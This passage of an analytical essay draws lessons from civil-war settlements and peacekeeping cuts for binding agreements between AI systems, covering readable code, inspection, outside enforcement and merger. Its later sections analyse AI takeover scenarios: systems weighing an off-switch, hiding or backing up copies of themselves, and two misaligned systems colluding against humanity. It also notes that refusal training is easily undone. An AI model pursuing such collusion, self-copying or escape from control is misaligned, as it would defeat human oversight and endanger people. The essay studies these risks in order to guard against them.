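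The peacekeepers' exit still mattered because they had occupied bases that both the army and the former rebels wanted, and fighting closely followed the handovers. EPON's *Sustaining Effective UN Peace Operations in the Future*, a synthesis by a network of research institutes, lists Mali among the places where a withdrawal under pressure left a security vacuum. Most likely, the government had already decided to retake the north and removed the peacekeepers partly because they were in the way. Their departure then determined when and where the war resumed.

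Mali also shows a weakness in any protection that depends on the host government's consent. The mission there had never promised to punish the government, but even a firm promise would have meant little if the government could cancel it.

EPON gives Darfur, in western Sudan, as another example. The mission there closed at the end of 2020, and mass killing returned in 2023. But the 2023 war began in Khartoum with a quarrel between the army and the RSF, so the withdrawal is unlikely to have started it, though it may have left civilians in Darfur without protection.

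### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

UN peacekeeping has been shrinking for a decade, but the decline in 2025 was unusually steep. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted fewer people in peace operations of all kinds at the end of 2025 than at the end of any other year since at least 2000.

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International personnel in all peace operations, December | 152,803 | 94,451 | 78,633 |
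| Those in sub-Saharan Africa | 110,181 | 69,913 | 55,229 |
| UN peacekeeping budget for the year from July | $7.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.4 billion |

The immediate cause was that member states had paid late or not at all, leaving UN operations about $2 billion short in July 2025. The UN responded by cutting spending on its operations by 15% and the number of troops and police in them by about 25%.

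Donors' arrears have little to do with whether peace is holding in a particular country, so these cuts are better evidence about cause and effect than the expulsion from Mali.

Some recent closures were political, however. Iraq asked the UN to end its political mission there, which closed in December 2025. In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end the force in Lebanon on 31 December 2026. The United States had wanted it to end four months earlier, while other members wanted the timing to depend on conditions in Lebanon. War drove out the Southern African force in eastern Congo, which closed in March 2025 after M23 had captured Goma and the force had taken casualties. Chen (2026), in *So long, farewell*, attributes the UN's retreat to a wider shift from making peace towards military stabilisation. Treating every recent reduction as a budget shock would therefore group together very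 different kinds of exit.

Even when a lack of money drives the cuts, their effect is hard to judge, as in South Sudan. The UN mission there had reduced its sites from 28 to 18 by early 2026, according to United Nations University's *Defaulting into Transition* (2026). It also lost helicopters and vehicles, so the remaining bases could send out fewer patrols. In Tambura, where the mission began closing its base in January, residents said they had become more afraid, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Fears of violence grow after UN peacekeepers leave Tambura*. But fighting between the parties to the 2018 agreement had been growing since late 2025, before most of the sites closed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the cuts.

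Researchers could instead compare districts that lost a base with similar districts that kept one. The money shortage forced the mission to close some bases, but its managers chose which ones, so selection could still distort the result. Districts that kept a base also lost patrols, so the comparison would understate the effect.

Cuts to foreign aid complicate the comparison further. Defense One's *USAID’s abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows* (2026) describes research on 870 African regions between March 2024 and November 2025. The sudden end of American aid in early 2025 increased conflict events and combat deaths by roughly 10%. The researchers suspect that the lack of warning did more harm than the loss of aid. A district that loses its peacekeepers may have lost much of its aid a few months earlier, so a study of peacekeeping cuts would have to separate their effects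 from those of the aid cuts.

The aid study is still a useful model because it shows that researchers can measure the effect of a sudden outside decision within months. If lack of warning is also what makes troop cuts dangerous, South Sudan's hurried base closures should do more damage than Liberia's ten-year withdrawal did. To test this, researchers would need to know when the mission announced each base's closure, stopped patrolling from it and shut it, and why the mission chose that base.

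## What does this evidence imply for binding agreements between AI systems?

The history of civil war settlements can help people see where a binding agreement between AI systems might fail, but not how often. Researchers have proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate where rational strangers would not, and in experiments, language models cooperate more when a game enforces their contracts automatically. But nobody can tamper with the enforcement in these proofs and experiments. With real systems, most proposed mechanisms would move the dangerous period instead of removing it, usually to the moment when a party gives up control or trusts an inspection.

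### Why writers on AI borrow from theories of war

Advanced AI systems, or the states and companies that run them, might prefer a deal to a fight but be unable to trust each other to keep it. In a 2020 paper, Allan Dafoe and colleagues listed commitment among the capabilities that AI systems need in order to cooperate, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, cites Fearon and Powell on how high stakes can lead agents to break their word even if they are usually reliable. It gives the example of the First World War, which Russia might have avoided if it could have credibly promised Germany not to expand its influence.

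Both papers warn that the ability to commit can also do harm, because systems can use it to make binding threats as well as binding promises. For example, two systems might have 100 to divide, and each would get 35 if they fought. If one irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 60, the other does best to accept 40. But if both make that commitment at the same time, they fight and get 35 each. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, which Hammond and colleagues call a "commitment race".

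Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Here too, fighting would destroy resources, so some peaceful division should be better for both sides. Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems would reach one. They would probably disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. AI systems could also gain power quickly and in sudden jumps, so people could not trust them to keep an earlier bargain.

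The closest parallel to disarmament is the off-switch, which Goldstein discusses. An AI system that accepts one becomes weaker, and the people who hold the switch can then break any promise they made in return. Goldstein also thinks AI systems without a state of their own might fight people in something like a civil war. That would make Walter's argument more relevant than theories about states, since the two sides could not withdraw behind a border after making peace.

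Formal models make these arguments more precise, but their conclusions depend on the payoffs they assume. In the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people choose whether to trust a powerful AI system or try to shut it down, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace is one possible equilibrium if the system would lose by confronting people, but conflict is the only equilibrium if it would gain or break even. The model doesn't show how likely a real system is to have such an incentive for confrontation.

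### How a powerful state might promise restraint

The most detailed recent work on credible promises concerns states that own AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if rivals might attack first because they feared it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It examines four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
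|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that an independent party holds in escrow |

The earlier invented example shows why sunk costs don't deter betrayal. The government gets 55 by keeping the deal and 90 by betraying the rebels. If it first spends 20 to show goodwill, these figures fall to 35 and 70, and betrayal still leaves it 35 better off. A deposit of 35 that the government loses only if it cheats would remove that advantage.

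Powerful AI could make any such deposit too small. If betrayal were worth 900, the deposit would have to be at least 845. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift", in which a country's leaders or their aims change after it makes the promise. Colombia's 2016 accord faced this problem when a president who opposed it took office.

One proposal is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state with overwhelming power might be able to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

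Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which remove an option. A state might build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. This would reassure rivals completely if they could confirm it, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably.

They conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible if rivals are unsure. That fits the earlier example, in which the rebels only need to believe that the chance of betrayal is below 37.5%.

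### Programs that read each other's code

Writers on AI have proposed four main ways for the systems themselves to make binding agreements.

| Mechanism | How it would bind the parties | Civil war counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Each system reads the other's program and cooperates only if the other will | None |
| Verified inspection | Inspectors check what each system can do and whether it complies | Verification |
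| Outside enforcement | People or a third AI system punish violations | Third-party guarantee |
| Merger | Both systems hand control to one successor with combined values | Integrated army and shared government |

Readable code has the strongest theoretical support. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

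*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by switching to a different one. In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each player then gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. But adding even a harmless comment to one program makes both defect.

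Later designs are less fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A simple program of this kind cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets two such programs both find their proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based designs also cooperate with one another.

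A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. With ε at 0.05, two such programs simulate each other about 20 times on average before one cooperates outright and ends the chain. A player who always defects against this program averages 1.10 (3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest), less than the 2 from cooperating. The idea is harder to extend to three players, because if each program separately simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and their number can grow without limit.

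Experiments came much later than the proofs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) identified only one published machine-learning study of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models to read 239 short programs and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled nearly every other meaningful label.

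Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had another model write programs for repeated games. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes used feints, but did not score much better than those opponents.

These programs were short Python scripts, which people and models can read. A modern AI system's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, which nobody can read in the same way. A system might therefore publish a genuine script and still act differently wherever the script doesn't control it. Readable code removes the vulnerable period only if the published code controls everything that matters and nobody can replace it later. Otherwise, a party becomes vulnerable when it relies on what it has read.

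### Inspection and outside enforcement

According to Patell and Guest, inspectors of AI systems would have to establish that the systems they know about are safe and that there are no others. The second task resembles the search for hidden weapons after a civil war. It might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres.

The findings of even a thorough inspection can go out of date quickly. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had changed the model since the inspection. After African civil wars, observers made no clear difference to how long peace lasted. Inspectors of AI systems might do better if they could learn more than observers can by watching soldiers in a camp, but they too would usually need someone to act on their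 findings.

Experiments on enforcement mostly give the players a perfect enforcer. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment makes them act as they proposed; otherwise, each acts freely. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma under these rules, and their trained agents earned more than agents using several rival methods.

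*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for encouraging cooperation, using six language models and four games. The models consistently defected when they played once without any mechanism. Contracts and mediators worked best. A contract moved payments between players depending on what they did, and a mediator chose for every player who delegated the decision to it. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed.

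*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models something closer to a real commitment problem. Two models crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move, but each started with chips of only one colour. In one version, they could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but those promises could be broken. In another, they negotiated a contract that the game carried out automatically, and a player who could not pay what it owed scored zero. The models cooperated more with contracts than with ordinary trading. Without contracts, they did poorly when only one player could finish alone, much as a government that can do well without a settlement has less reason to offer good terms.

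The enforcers in these experiments always intervene, cost nothing to run and favour nobody. The experiments are good evidence that language models can use reliable enforcement, but they don't show that anyone could reliably enforce agreements between powerful AI systems.

People could guarantee an agreement between two AI systems as long as they control something both systems need, such as electricity or computer chips. They would still face the problem Walter described, because punishing a violation might be worse for them than ignoring it. A third AI system could be faster and more consistent, but one strong enough to punish both parties might also be strong enough to dominate them. The parties could keep the power to switch it off, but then they could escape enforcement, as Mali's government did when it told the peacekeepers to leave. They would be most vulnerable when they gave up that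 power.

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they would gain more from trade with people and lose more from war. Courts could enforce ordinary contracts, but not a promise by a party strong enough to overthrow the courts. Trade would have to be worth more to that party than a takeover. Suppose trade is worth 3 units a month to an AI system and a takeover certain to succeed is worth 1,000. Trading forever is worth more only if the system values a gain next month at over 99.7% of the same gain this month. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also uses bargaining theory to argue against relying on a lasting partnership once AI is far more capable than people.

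### Merging into one successor

Two AI systems might avoid having to police each other by building a single successor that pursues both sets of goals. Civil war settlements cannot merge the parties' aims, but an integrated army and a shared government are attempts at something similar. The idea of a joint successor is mostly conjecture, and the term "combined values" itself needs careful definition.

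Suppose the successor divides 100 units of resources between system A's goals and system B's, and maximises

0.55a + 0.45b

where a and b are the amounts each receives. It will give all 100 to A, because every unit adds more to the total there. If it instead maximises 0.55 ln(a) + 0.45 ln(b), in which extra resources matter less as a side gets more, it will give A 55 and B 45. A small difference in weights can thus decide everything or very little, depending on the formula. Johnson's finding that joining an army helps rebels only if they also share its command is a similar warning that an agreement to merge says little about who will be in charge.

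A merger could end the rivalry permanently, since there would no longer be two parties. But each system must first check that the successor has the agreed values, and then give up its own power to resist. If the successor has a hidden flaw that favours one system, the other will discover it too late to resist. In the earlier example, rebels who put the chance of betrayal at 40% refused to disarm, and they would refuse a merger at the same odds even if it took only a second. A faster handover leaves less time for one side to attack, but it does not prevent earlier deception.

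Another risk is that the successor may design a successor of its own. Patell and Guest describe a possible remedy: each system refuses to help build its successor unless that successor carries the same guarantee. They warn that this would be very hard to achieve and could make it impossible to correct mistakes in the original goals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hidden rifles don't multiply, but an AI system that hides one copy of itself could have thousands as soon as it finds computers to run them. Copying can also protect a weaker party, because a backup in a safe place might survive a betrayal. In the earlier example, the government keeps its word if the rebels are likely enough to survive and fight again. A backup would deter betrayal in the same way only if the restored system could get enough computing power to be dangerous.

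AI systems may also act much faster than people, so one might complete a violation before a human committee could meet. In Mozambique, United Nations troops took about seven months to reach full strength. Automatic enforcement could respond quickly enough, but it might punish honest mistakes. When the Mozambican government miscounted its own troops, the parties had time to sort out the error.

The most serious difference between civil wars and conflicts between AI systems may be the lack of a stronger outsider to enforce an agreement. Britain could threaten the Rhodesian army because Britain was far more powerful. The most capable AI systems might have no such enforcer, and people might be able to enforce agreements only between weaker systems.

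Hazard ratios from civil wars therefore can't carry over to AI agreements. Fortna's estimate of 0.32 compares peace with and without peacekeepers after one set of wars. That ratio would cut a 10% risk of failure to about 3%, but a 90% risk only to about 52%, and nobody knows the underlying risk for AI agreements. The ratio would also change with the stakes. In the earlier example, a guarantor that imposes an expected loss of 40 deters a government that would get 90 from betrayal, but not one that would get 200.

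Some qualitative lessons are more likely to apply, because they depend on the parties' incentives and not on anything particular to human societies:

- A party that keeps some means of protecting itself needs a less reliable guarantor.
- A guarantor should stop protecting any party that breaks the terms.
- Neither party should be able to cancel the enforcement alone.
- Both should finish giving up their weapons, or whatever takes their place, before a contest that one of them will lose.

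The last point rests mainly on the cases of Angola and Mozambique, so it is a reasonable precaution rather than an established rule. Lessons about police reform, elections or foreign aid are much less likely to apply.

### Agreements that people should not want

If AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, their inability to trust each other may protect people. For example, two such systems might each get a payoff of 25 from living peacefully with humans. Victory over humanity would be worth 100, but each has only a 10% chance of winning alone, so neither attacks. Together they would have a 60% chance. If they can bind themselves to divide the gains equally, each expects 30 from a joint attack, so they attack. If they can't, and would destroy half of the gains fighting each other afterwards, each expects only 15, so they stay at peace.

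For this reason Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, to make it harder for them to act together. This could also make it harder for rival systems to avoid a war that would harm everyone. How better commitment affects people depends on who can use it and for what.

Courts refuse to enforce contracts to commit crimes, and people who controlled the enforcement of AI agreements could likewise refuse to enforce harmful ones. Programs that bind each other by reading each other's code would not need anyone else to enforce their agreements. Regulators could still inspect readable code for harmful agreements, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, but only if the systems made their agreements where people could see them.
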